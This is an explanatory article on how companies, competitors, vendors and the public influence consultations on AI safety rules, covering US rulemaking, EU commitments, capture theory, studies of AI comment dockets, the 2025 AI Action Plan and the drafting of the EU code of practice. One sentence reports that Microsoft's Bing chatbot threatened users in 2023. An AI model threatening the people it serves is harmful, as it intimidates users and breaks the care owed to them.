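# Influence of interested parties on public consultation about AI safety rules

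## Consultations, market tests and commitments, and who speaks in them

In a public consultation, a government body asks outsiders to comment on a question or a draft before it decides. Governments have relied on consultations in writing safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI), such as how developers test powerful models or how services label generated images. Officials need the answers because the companies that build AI systems know things about them that nobody in government knows. But those companies will also bear the cost of the rules, their rivals may gain from them, and other firms hope to sell the audits, watermarks or age checks that the rules might require. Economists and lawyers have worried for decades about what happens to a rule when the parties with money at stake submit most of the comments.

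Market tests and commitments raise the same worry as consultations. A commitment is a promise a company makes to solve a problem, which it may give voluntarily or an authority may make binding. In a market test, a competition authority asks the company's rivals and customers whether its proposed commitments would solve the problem.

### How the procedures work

In the United States, section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* sets out how agencies must consult on binding rules. The agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, stating the legal authority for the rule and either its substance or the issues involved. It must then let "interested persons" submit written data, views or arguments; an oral hearing is usually optional. Section 553 does not define "interested", so a company, its competitor and a parent can all comment. After considering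 the submissions, the agency must include in the final rule a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. Any interested person may also petition for a new rule or the repeal of an old one.

Section 553 exempts general statements of policy from these duties, and it lets an agency skip them when it finds good cause. Much of what US agencies have asked the public about AI concerns policy plans or voluntary guidance, where section 553 does not require them to explain what they did with the comments.

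A market test starts when a company under investigation offers to change its conduct and the authority considers accepting the offer instead of banning the conduct. In the European Union, the procedure is based on the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2002). Under this regulation, the European Commission publishes a summary of the case and the offer, and third parties have a month to send observations, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

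The economist Wambach (2015), in *Notes for the 3rd E.CA Competition Law and Economics Expert Forum*, pointed out that in a market test the Commission only asks for views on a remedy, and he suggested that authorities run real trials for a limited period instead. He also criticised how little reasoning authorities provide. They make a preliminary assessment, give little or no explanation, and issue a decision that in practice nobody can challenge in substance. Because the authority can adjust an offer clause by clause, Wambach expected special interests to press for changes in their own favour, and he thought the opaque process would help them.

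Companies also make commitments outside any investigation. In 2023 AI developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Either the company or a government that wants a quick result can start such a process. Outsiders have no right to respond, the company chooses what to publish about its compliance, and the government has no decision to justify. Cavicchi, writing on EU competition law, notes that the Commission can enforce the binding commitments it accepts under the regulation, but could not enforce the informal settlements it once used to close cases.

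Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts from government, universities and think tanks for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). Some feared that companies' voluntary pledges set the agenda for regulation, because legislators start from the practices that companies have already described. Wei and colleagues add that this need not be harmful, since a company's own rules may be good.

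### What each party wants

A regulated firm usually wants its duties to be cheap to meet or vague. A vague duty is often a cheap one, because the firm is the first to interpret it. Most of the experts in the study by Wei and colleagues worried that industry influence would produce weak AI rules or none. They mentioned attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models in the EU's AI Act and to raise the Act's compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a model counts as advanced. A higher threshold leaves fewer models under the strictest duties.

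Regulated firms sometimes ask for strict rules. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, since they would avoid new spending on compliance while their competitors had to catch up.

Competitors want the rule to put costs on somebody else. Wambach's notes give an example from the Commission's investigation of Google, which had given its own specialised search services prominence over rival ones. One remedy under discussion would have placed three rival services in a box at the top of the page beside Google's own. The rivals would have gained, but Wambach argued that restaurants and hotels might have lost, because they would have depended more on those search services. A competitor's answer is therefore good evidence of its own needs but weaker evidence of its customers' needs.

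Vendors sell products that a rule may require, and they want it to require theirs because that raises demand. Their interest in how costs are described is opposite to that of regulated firms. For example, a firm that must buy audits has reason to call them expensive and useless, and the auditor has reason to say the opposite. One company can also hold more than one of these positions, for instance by building models and selling a tool that detects their output.

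The people who would be harmed seldom take part. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. One of their interviewees cited another count, in which 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held that year were with the AI industry. These figures measure access, which may not bring influence, but they do show whose account of a problem officials hear most often.

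### Why the public is mostly absent

The economist Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, explained the imbalance without assuming that anybody is corrupt or apathetic. If a million people would each gain a little from a safety rule, each gets the benefit whether or not he helped to win it, and one letter will hardly change the outcome. A rational, self-interested person therefore leaves the work to others, even if all million agree on the goal. The exceptions are groups that can coerce their members, groups that offer a separate reward for joining, and small groups, where one member may gain enough to justify paying for the whole effort alone.

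Olson's best evidence is the history of the American Farm Bureau, whose members got priority help from the government's agricultural advisers. In the 1920s the Bureau was winning legislation that farmers liked, but its membership fell from 466,000 in 1921 to 163,000 in 1933. Olson argues that membership fell because the advisers became less closely tied to the Bureau, which made it easier for non-members to get their help. The legislation gave farmers no reason to join because it helped members and non-members alike.

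People who cite Olson often leave out his distinction between a single industry and business as a whole. A single industry is a small group and has disproportionate power over questions that matter mainly to itself. Business as a whole is a large group and has the same trouble organising as any other, and Olson thought the national business federations were no stronger than organised labour. His argument implies that AI companies will do best on narrow clauses, such as a threshold or an exemption that few voters have heard of. On the broad question of whether to regulate at all, they face other organised groups.

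George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. American oil refiners had sought import quotas that cost consumers $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to them. Stigler explained that refiners would have had to share the cash with every newcomer to the business. He argued that industries with enough political power therefore prefer rules that keep newcomers out, and noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

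The theory of capture grew from this article, although Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Even friendly readers think he overclaimed. An anniversary essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, puts this first in its list of the article's weaknesses.

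Wei and colleagues use a stricter and more useful definition of capture, under which the outcome must go against the public interest and result from industry influence. Most of their interviewees did not think that US policy on AI met this definition in early 2024. Few worried about barriers to newcomers either, and one remarked that the idea hardly applies when training a model costs a billion dollars. That is a fair point about the most advanced models, but it applies less to the many smaller firms that adapt existing models or build products on them.

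Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed how a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. At a price p, the dominant firm sells whatever part of total demand D the fringe does not supply:

x = D(p) − S(p, a)

Here S is the supply of the fringe and a is the strength of the cost-raising strategy, which may be a product standard that the dominant firm has lobbied for. The dominant firm's profit is px − C(x, a), where C is its total cost. A stronger standard raises the small firms' marginal cost, so they supply less at any price, and the dominant firm can sell the same output at a higher price. The standard increases the dominant firm's profit if it raises the price by more than it raises the firm's average cost.

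How far the price rises depends on the buyers. It rises by the full increase in the small firms' marginal cost if buyers cannot cut their purchases at all, but it does not move, and the strategy fails, if they leave at the slightest increase. Suppose a testing duty adds 5 to the cost of each unit for the small firms and 1 for the leader. If buyers cannot cut their purchases, the price rises by 5 and the leader gains 4 on every unit it sells. The leader does not have to drive anybody out of business and, unlike a firm that undercuts its rivals, need not lose money first.

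Rules whose benefits to health or safety outweigh their costs can still reduce competition, according to the economist Sam Peltzman. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, reports two of his examples. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe far more easily than small ones, and many small banks left the market after the US financial reforms of 2010. An uneven cost is a reason to investigate a rule, but it proves little by itself.

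The legal scholar Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, traced the problem to the consultation process itself. US agencies must consider all the relevant material they receive, however long or technical, whereas courts cap the length of briefs. A well-funded party can therefore keep sending data, memoranda and objections, backed by the threat of a lawsuit. Public-interest groups drop out because they run out of staff and money and struggle to explain highly technical disputes to their donors, which leaves the agency dealing with one party alone. Wagner calls this information capture, meaning control over a decision through the volume or complexity of the information a party supplies. It can happen even when officials are honest and nobody intends it.

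Wagner drew her evidence from US environmental rules, and it is unclear how far the mechanism has reached AI. Only one of the 17 experts in the study by Wei and colleagues mentioned information overload, referring to the comments that companies sent on a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Nine mentioned information management, which mostly means companies withholding facts about their models and training data. Wagner counts secrecy among the burdens that shut others out, so the two findings are compatible. An agency may receive many pages from a company and still lack the figure it needs. More procedure might not help either. Bagley argues in *The Procedure Fetish* that strict procedural rules discourage capture less directly than administrative lawyers commonly claim.

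### Three questions about a definition of harm

A rule's definition of harm states what injury the rule prevents, how to measure that injury and which precautions prevent it. The definition is more settled when the rule names the injury and sets a measurable threshold, and when experts agree on which precautions prevent the injury.

Interested parties can use any question that a rule leaves unanswered. If a rule aims only at "unsafe AI", each party can name the injury that suits its product or budget. If the rule specifies the injury but no threshold, the parties argue about how much is too much. If experts disagree about what works, vendors compete to supply the answer. A rule can also look complete when it isn't. The compute threshold in the EU's AI Act is measurable, but it measures the size of a training effort, and linking that to any particular injury takes judgement.

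An invented example shows why measurement matters. A regulator will adopt a safety measure if its benefit exceeds its cost. The measure costs a firm 2 units of money, but the firm claims that it costs 10.

Suppose first that an independent body has found the benefit of the measure to be 12. The regulator keeps the measure because even the exaggerated cost is lower than the benefit, so it doesn't need to find out whether the firm lied.

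If the measured benefit is 6, the firm's claim of a higher cost defeats a measure that was worth having. But the regulator knows that the decision depends on whether the cost is below 6. An auditor only has to show that it is, without establishing that the true cost is 2.

If nobody has measured the benefit and serious estimates run from 1 to 20, an audit of the cost no longer settles the case, because even the true cost of 2 falls inside that range. The firm will cite studies near 1 and the vendor will cite studies near 20, so the outcome depends on whose estimate the regulator accepts.

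An exaggerated cost changes the decision only when the benefit lies between the true cost and the claimed one, here between 2 and 10. With a firm measurement of the benefit, the regulator can see whether it falls in that range. The example depends on a measuring body that no party controls, which is often the hardest thing to arrange. Wambach observed that in digital markets the company that holds the data becomes the expert, sometimes the only one.

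### The case against precision

Some critics doubt that a clear definition protects anybody, because interested parties can lobby for the definition too. Stigler gave an early example. By the early 1930s every American state limited the dimensions and weight of trucks. A weight limit does well on all three questions: heavy trucks damage roads, the threshold is a number of pounds, and a lighter load does less damage. Yet Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station and only 7,000 if it served two or more. A truck does the same damage in either case, but one that runs between two stations competes with the railway.

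Stigler then compared the states' limits with the number of trucks on farms, the average length of a railway haul, and the share of good roads. Railways lost mainly short hauls to trucks, so he expected them to resist less where hauls were long. For four-wheel trucks, all three factors were related to the limits as he expected and together accounted for about half of the variation. Each additional 100 miles of average haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher. For six-wheel trucks the fit was much poorer, and the effect of road quality was not statistically significant, although Stigler described all three variables as significant. These are correlations across fewer than 50 states, but they suggest that both the public's interest in its roads and the railways' interest in weakening their competitors influenced the limits.

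The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed described similar moves in AI policy. One, an AI ethics researcher, complained that companies promote the diversity of people in generated text and images as the measure of ethical AI, which the researcher considered only a small part of the problem. The former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds", where they have more data and skill than the officials they face. If so, a more exact definition may make it harder to take part, as Wagner feared, and leave even fewer participants on the public side.

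Both effects can be real. Precision does not stop lobbying, and it may favour those who can afford engineers, but it makes the lobbying visible to outsiders. Anyone can see that something is wrong with a weight limit that depends on railway stations, whereas the same problem would have been hidden in a duty to load trucks "reasonably".

### A test of influence

Showing that a party influenced a rule takes five pieces of evidence: the text before the party spoke, what the party asked for, the text afterwards, who gained from the change, and what else might explain it. Without the earlier text, an observer cannot tell whether a clause is new or was there all along. The request must also come before the change and match it closely. A request to move a threshold from one number to another is stronger evidence than a general plea for "flexibility", which fits almost any amendment. Identifying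 who gained can also show that the main beneficiary was not the party that asked.

Ruling out other explanations for a change takes the most work. A company may have had the better argument, perhaps by showing that a test the draft required does not exist. Wei and colleagues stress that some industry participation is desirable for this reason. The authority may have discovered that the law gave it no power to impose the clause, or several parties with opposed interests may have asked for the same thing. Shapiro, in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, treats BP's 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill as a fairly clear case of capture, because the failure to protect the public was abject and the industry's influence considerable. He finds judgement harder when an agency has merely adopted policies that the regulated firms favour. Stigler's study of trucks is a useful model because it put the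 innocent explanation, good roads, into the same equation as the railways' interest.

The test compares published texts, so it cannot detect influence on the first draft or on the decision not to write one. In the study by Wei and colleagues, 15 of the 17 experts named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, more than named any other channel. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public. Industry may therefore have influenced a rule that did not change between draft and final version, and the requests that affected a rule may not be the published ones.

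## Comments to US agencies on artificial intelligence

A US agency that wants the public's views on AI can either propose a rule or issue a request for information. A proposed rule goes through notice and comment under section 553, and a court can strike down the final rule if the agency ignored an important objection. A request for information comes earlier and contains questions instead of a draft rule. The agency may respond to the comments with a report, a plan, voluntary guidance or nothing.

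Researchers can look for commenters' influence by comparing a proposed rule with the final one. A request for information provides no draft, and the closest substitute is the wording of the agency's questions. Much of the evidence about AI comes from such requests, so it is stronger on what commenters submit than on what they achieve.

### What commenters submit

Agencies collect the comments on each proposal or request in a public file called a docket. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington studied the sources that commenters cited. They searched the Federal Register for eight terms, such as "frontier model" and "large language model", and found 208 notices. They kept 40 dockets, from 10 agencies, that were strongly related to AI and had led to a published government response. These dockets had received 13,698 comments.

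The analysis covered 2,664 comments, about 19% of the total. The researchers removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, 8,327 of them from individuals, because earlier work had found that such short comments were unlikely to contain much substance. The researchers also removed files without readable text, reports and articles that commenters had attached, and copies of letters from mass campaigns. The main regression table lists only 26 dockets, so the filters seem to have removed every comment from the other 14.

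The results therefore describe organisations and a minority of unusually thorough individuals. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compared calls for comment on AI in three countries, found that the mix of respondents varied with outreach and the design of the consultation. In Australia, individuals made up 36% of respondents and firms 23.7%.

Tran and colleagues extracted the citations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, using separate prompts for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. They compared its output with 101 comments they had marked by hand. The model found about 90% of the sentences that cited something, and about 82% of the sentences it returned were correct. The researchers then sorted 26,540 cited sources into research articles, legal citations, government resources and websites. Websites, a broad category that includes both technical reports and company blog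 posts, made up 54% of the total.

The researchers also sorted commenters into six groups: businesses, trade associations and coalitions, civil society organisations, universities, government bodies and individuals. An AI tool assigned each organisation an industry code and got 84 out of 100 test cases right. The researchers kept only the high-confidence codes and merged them into broad groups, which probably hides many of the remaining errors.

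### How much each group cites

Longer comments cite more, so a fair comparison has to allow for length. Tran and colleagues used a negative binomial regression, a method for counts in which a few cases are very large. In simplified form, their model is:

log(expected citations) = a + b(type) + c × log(words) + u(organisation) + v(docket)

The term b measures how far a type of commenter differs from businesses, the comparison group. The terms u and v give each organisation and each docket its own baseline, because the same organisations comment repeatedly and some requests invite more citation than others. Raising e to the power b gives the ratio of a group's citations to those of businesses for comments of equal length. A business comment of typical length has an expected 4.01 citations. The last column of the table multiplies that figure by each group's ratio.

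| Type of commenter | Citations relative to businesses | 95% confidence interval | Expected citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.00 | – | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.79 | 2.5 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33 to 2.08 | 6.7 |
| Government | 2.15 | 1.29 to 3.59 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 1.83 to 2.95 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 1.74 to 3.32 | 9.6 |

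The gap in citations between businesses and the other organisations is large, but trade associations, government bodies, civil society organisations and universities did not differ significantly from one another, so their order is uncertain. A comment's length matters about as much as who submitted it. A comment twice as long has an estimated 2.4 times as many citations, approximately.

The groups also cited different kinds of sources. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate, a much higher ratio than for all sources combined. Civil society organisations cited every kind of source at least twice as often as businesses did. Compared with businesses, trade associations cited legal sources 3.3 times as often, government sources 2.3 times as often, and research about as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms and their associations divide the work, with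 firms submitting informal comments and associations arguing from law. If so, counting the two separately understates how well the regulated industry documents its case.

Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited themselves at least once, but 38 accounted for 54.8% of all self-citations. The 38 comprised 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. The researchers had expected businesses to cite themselves more often than other commenters did, because an earlier study of food companies' submissions on public health had found that pattern. Here, differences between types of commenter were no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

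Among research articles alone, universities cited their own work most (40.3% of their citations, compared with 15.6% for businesses). This contradicts a statement in the paper's discussion that business commenters refer to their own research most often. About 64% of the research that businesses self-cited consisted of preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure comes from only 117 self-citations, and Tran and colleagues suggest studying it further.

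### What the citation counts leave open

Tran and colleagues conclude that their data give little support to the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. The counts undermine one version of that idea, in which companies overwhelm agencies with footnotes. They are weaker evidence against Wagner's version, which concerns volume and complexity, because the model holds length constant. The researchers also removed attachments, where a well-funded party might put most of its material.

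Citations are a poor measure of technical complexity too. A company that tells an agency what its own model can do may cite nobody, because only the company has that information. Such a claim isn't counted as evidence when citations are the measure, although officials may have no way to check it.

Tran and colleagues describe civil society organisations as "honest brokers", the political scientist Roger Pielke's term for experts who widen the choices open to officials. They describe businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow the choices to the one they favour. The data do not show which policy any comment supported, and the researchers did not examine how commenters used each source. The label of honest broker is therefore a guess about motive, because a campaign group that cites forty sources for a single demand is still an advocate.

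The study also does not measure the comments' effect, because many of the dockets never led to a regulation. Researchers have had to look to other subjects for evidence of influence.

### Whether comments change rules

Early studies of US rulemaking found little evidence that businesses had disproportionate influence through their comments, according to a literature review by Tran and colleagues. But with more data, the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors found that agencies respond to both the number and content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules.

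In a more sceptical study published in 2026, Alexander Love examined what happened when agencies cited comments in 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. Roughly two-thirds of the citations came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will survive a lawsuit while they keep control of the policy.

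Both findings can be right. An agency's citation of a comment is a bad measure of the comment's influence, and counting citations would overstate the power of large companies. But about a third of the citations came with a change, and the advantage Yackee found could come from those cases. Even in those cases, the comment may not have caused the change, since the agency may have had other reasons.

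Other studies in the same review examine what influences officials. In a survey answered by 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency, most of those asked valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Mass campaigns have little measurable effect on final rules. One detailed comment from an organisation with engineers is therefore likely to have more influence than the same letter sent by ten thousand citizens.

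It is harder to say whether these results apply to AI. Yackee and Love studied binding rules, which agencies have to defend in court. An agency that has only requested information has less reason to discuss the comments it rejects, so outsiders lack even the imperfect evidence that Love used.

### The AI Action Plan

The largest consultation on AI policy under the second Trump administration was a request for information on the AI Action Plan, which an executive order of 23 January 2025 had called for. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued the request on 6 February, and the White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) encouraged "the American people" to respond by 15 March.

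NITRD, the federal office that collected the comments, stated the plan's aims before anyone commented, in its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). The plan would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation". The harm described in these aims is harm that regulation does to companies. The request doesn't define when a requirement becomes unnecessary, so each company could present its own costs as the problem.

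Respondents could write about anything to do with AI, as the consultancy ML Strategies (2025) noted, although the request specifically mentioned data centres, chips, open-source development and procurement. Organisations that followed AI policy professionally were better prepared to respond. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil society group, supported the request and prepared ten recommendations. It advised other commenters in its guidance to study the executive orders and procurement memoranda of both the Trump and Biden administrations before writing.

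More than 10,000 comments arrived. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in exchange for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. It also wanted the law to protect the training of models on copyrighted material. Google asked for federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models and for copyright exceptions that would permit training. Anthropic emphasised government testing of models for national security risks, tighter controls on chip exports and more electricity for data centres.

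Some of the people who would lose out if those copyright requests were granted responded with template letters. Tran and colleagues reproduce two, from an artist in the animation industry and a small business owner, as examples of the duplicates they removed from their data. Both letters accuse OpenAI and Google of demanding "special carve outs in copyright law", in almost identical words. Removing duplicates is reasonable in a study of citations, but it makes a dispute between AI companies and thousands of creative workers much less visible in the data than it was to the officials who received the comments.

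The administration published the plan in July 2025, and it only partly matched the companies' requests. It adopted no copyright exception for training, although copyright was the subject on which OpenAI and Google had been most specific. It directed federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding but left states free to pass "prudent" laws, which was less than the override the companies had wanted. The plan also assigned a centre in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models for national security risks, in line with Anthropic's request.

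None of this is strong evidence that comments changed the outcome. The executive order and the request were already hostile to burdensome rules. The Senate had already considered using federal money to discourage state AI laws, and voted 99 to 1 to drop the idea from a budget bill a few weeks before the plan appeared. The testing centre already existed under an earlier name. OpenAI and Google may have influenced the administration through meetings or its choice of staff, but comparing their comments with the plan cannot show this. They did not get what they asked for on copyright, where a match would have been easiest to see.

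### Influence outside the docket

The experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues mostly described influence that would not appear in a docket. Besides agenda-setting, 13 of the 17 named advocacy and 10 named academic capture, in which companies influence the research that officials later rely on. Seven named the media, and seven named officials' deference to high-status people. The experts were reporting what they had noticed or suspected, and nobody has checked their reports against decisions.

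*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony, and by Leach's account they overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. She argues that their descriptions of AI made some kinds of regulation seem natural and others infeasible or even anti-American. Her evidence is about how the debate was framed, and she does not trace any clause of a law to a witness.

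*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues presented in 2026, makes the broadest claim about capture. The team listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from periods around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international summits on AI. The team found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and 49 articles contained an argument that justified them, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

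Two members of the team read each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44, and none of the same for 35. They discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus or dropped the label. Discussion corrects oversights, but another pair of readers might not have arrived at the same 249 labels.

The choice of articles also affected the result. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum and in 3% of those from Reuters. The revolving door, in which officials take jobs in the industry they oversaw or the reverse, appeared in 24% and 5%. The researchers chose the forum articles because they dealt with capture, so these figures are weak evidence of how common lobbying is. The Reuters figure for lobbying may also be low because routine lobbying is seldom considered news.

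Even perfect agreement between readers would not establish capture in the stricter sense, which requires a decision against the public interest and evidence that industry caused it. Several of the mechanisms, including promoting a technology without evidence, complaining of unfair rules and disregarding existing law, involve no regulatory decision. A company can break copyright law, for example, without having captured a regulator. A government's adoption of the industry's framing is closer to capture, but officials may have held the same view already. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued more generally that agreement between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself prove capture.

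Birhane and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the study descriptive and interpretive, and say it cannot show correlation or causation between the mechanisms and regulatory outcomes. They are less careful in their public summary, where they describe all 100 articles as published around the four events, although they selected a quarter of them another way, and present the 249 instances as cases that fit patterns of capture. The study is useful as a list of cases to investigate, but an investigator would still need the draft, the request and the final text to show that any of them affected regulation.

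### Calls for more evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding more evidence before regulating can serve to delay regulation. This form of influence would be easy to miss in both the comments and the news, because asking for evidence sounds like good practice. Their examples include Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of a California AI safety bill, which he justified partly by the lack of empirical evidence, and an investor's argument that governments should wait until they understand the extra risk that AI adds to existing computer systems.

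Casper and colleagues accept the value of evidence but argue that a regulator who demands a very high standard of proof will neglect risks that companies conceal, that are hard to measure, or that have no precedent. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers can readily detect a model's openly offensive statements about a group, but find subtler bias harder to detect. A disaster that has not yet happened leaves no data, and the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded.

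Casper and colleagues also argue from history, noting that industries facing rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change funded research that cast doubt on the risks and told governments to wait for certainty. To show the likeness to the debate over AI, they print three unattributed quotations and invite readers to guess which concerns AI. The quotations come from a doctor's testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on the climate, and members of Congress writing about the California bill. The exercise is memorable but proves little, since an honest sceptic would use the same words.

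A 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Five of the 17, including a vice-president at Meta and several founders of AI firms, had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. A later notice said that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. Readers should have known about these ties, although they do not make the argument wrong.

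The reply to Casper and colleagues rests on the word "committal", since Bommasani and his co-authors did not ask governments to do nothing until the science was settled. A strict rule against the wrong risk can be costly and hard to repeal, whereas a duty to report incidents or publish test results commits a government to little and produces the missing evidence. Bommasani and others developed this position in *Science* in 2025, arguing that policy should help generate evidence as well as rely on it. Casper and colleagues want something close to this, as they propose 15 regulatory objectives for finding and studying risks. They also warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence as part of one camp.

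The remaining dispute is over how much evidence is enough, and the lack of a clear definition of harm helps those who want to wait. If a government has specified the injury and the measurement that would justify a rule, the demand for more evidence ends when somebody takes that measurement. Otherwise, each new study can prompt a request for another. Tran and colleagues suspect that businesses call for evidence-based policy as a delaying tactic, because the same businesses cite so little evidence in their comments. They cannot confirm this from their data, because they did not compare firms that made such calls with firms that did not.

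## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

Most US agencies that asked for comments on AI had not published a draft, so outsiders can rarely tell which commenters' requests changed anything. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, offers better evidence of influence. Its drafters published three drafts and a final text between November 2024 and July 2025. They explained many of their changes in notes, which often mention the kind of participant who had complained.

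### What a company gains by signing

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, the companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the EU market. All providers must have a policy for complying with copyright law, and most must document their models. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models, must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

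The code explains how to meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), this involves less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than other methods. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), an analysis by a Dutch AI policy organisation, describes signing as the "default and straightforward" way to demonstrate compliance.

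Signing the code does not guarantee that a company complies. According to the preamble to each draft, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the code is an interim measure until Europe has a harmonised standard. Companies that followed such a technical standard would be presumed to comply.

According to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), a company that refuses to sign the code has the same legal duties but must do extra work to show that its own methods are equally effective. Paul Nemitz is a former director at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society, an AI governance group. Officials will probably judge a non-signatory's methods against the code, so its wording matters even to companies that never sign it.

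### The drafting process

The AI Office, a unit of the Commission, appointed 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. It chose them partly for their independence, including a lack of financial interests. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Rishi Bommasani, who had co-written the 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy. In a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs and vice-chairs describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking.

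An opening consultation closed in September 2024 with 427 submissions. The experts published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2024) in November and received 354 submissions on it. They published the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2024) on 19 December, asked for comments by 15 January, and received 336. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) followed in March, with comments due by the end of that month. The Act required a final text by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

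The roughly 1,000 participants did not all have the same access. The most detailed account is *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate influence on politics. It draws on interviews with insiders, many of them anonymous, and on confidential lobbying papers.

Every participant could answer the surveys on the drafts and attend working groups and plenary meetings. According to the investigation, participants had to submit questions for these meetings beforehand through an online platform, where others voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. During the meetings, participants could not unmute themselves or write comments, but they could react to other speakers with emojis.

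Model providers could do all this and also attend separate workshops with the chairs. The investigation reports that 15 US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the invitation list. Insiders said that the other participants never received the minutes they had been promised. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, said the organisers told them there that only minor changes were still possible.

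Short deadlines made the difference larger because many civil society groups had one or two people following the whole process. The third draft arrived nearly a month late and without notice, and participants sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot on a document before they had seen it.

In June 2025, while the experts were finishing the text, Nemitz and Oueslati also alleged that a few leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. Nemitz had worked at the Commission until that year and may have been well informed, but the article does not name the companies or the source of the claim.

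### The list of systemic risks

The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact must come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale. The Act left the code to identify which types of risk fit this definition.

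Signatories must assess every risk on the list, but they have more freedom to decide whether any other risk is systemic for their model. The table shows how the drafters treated each risk in the four versions.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
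| Loss of control over AI | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Harmful manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
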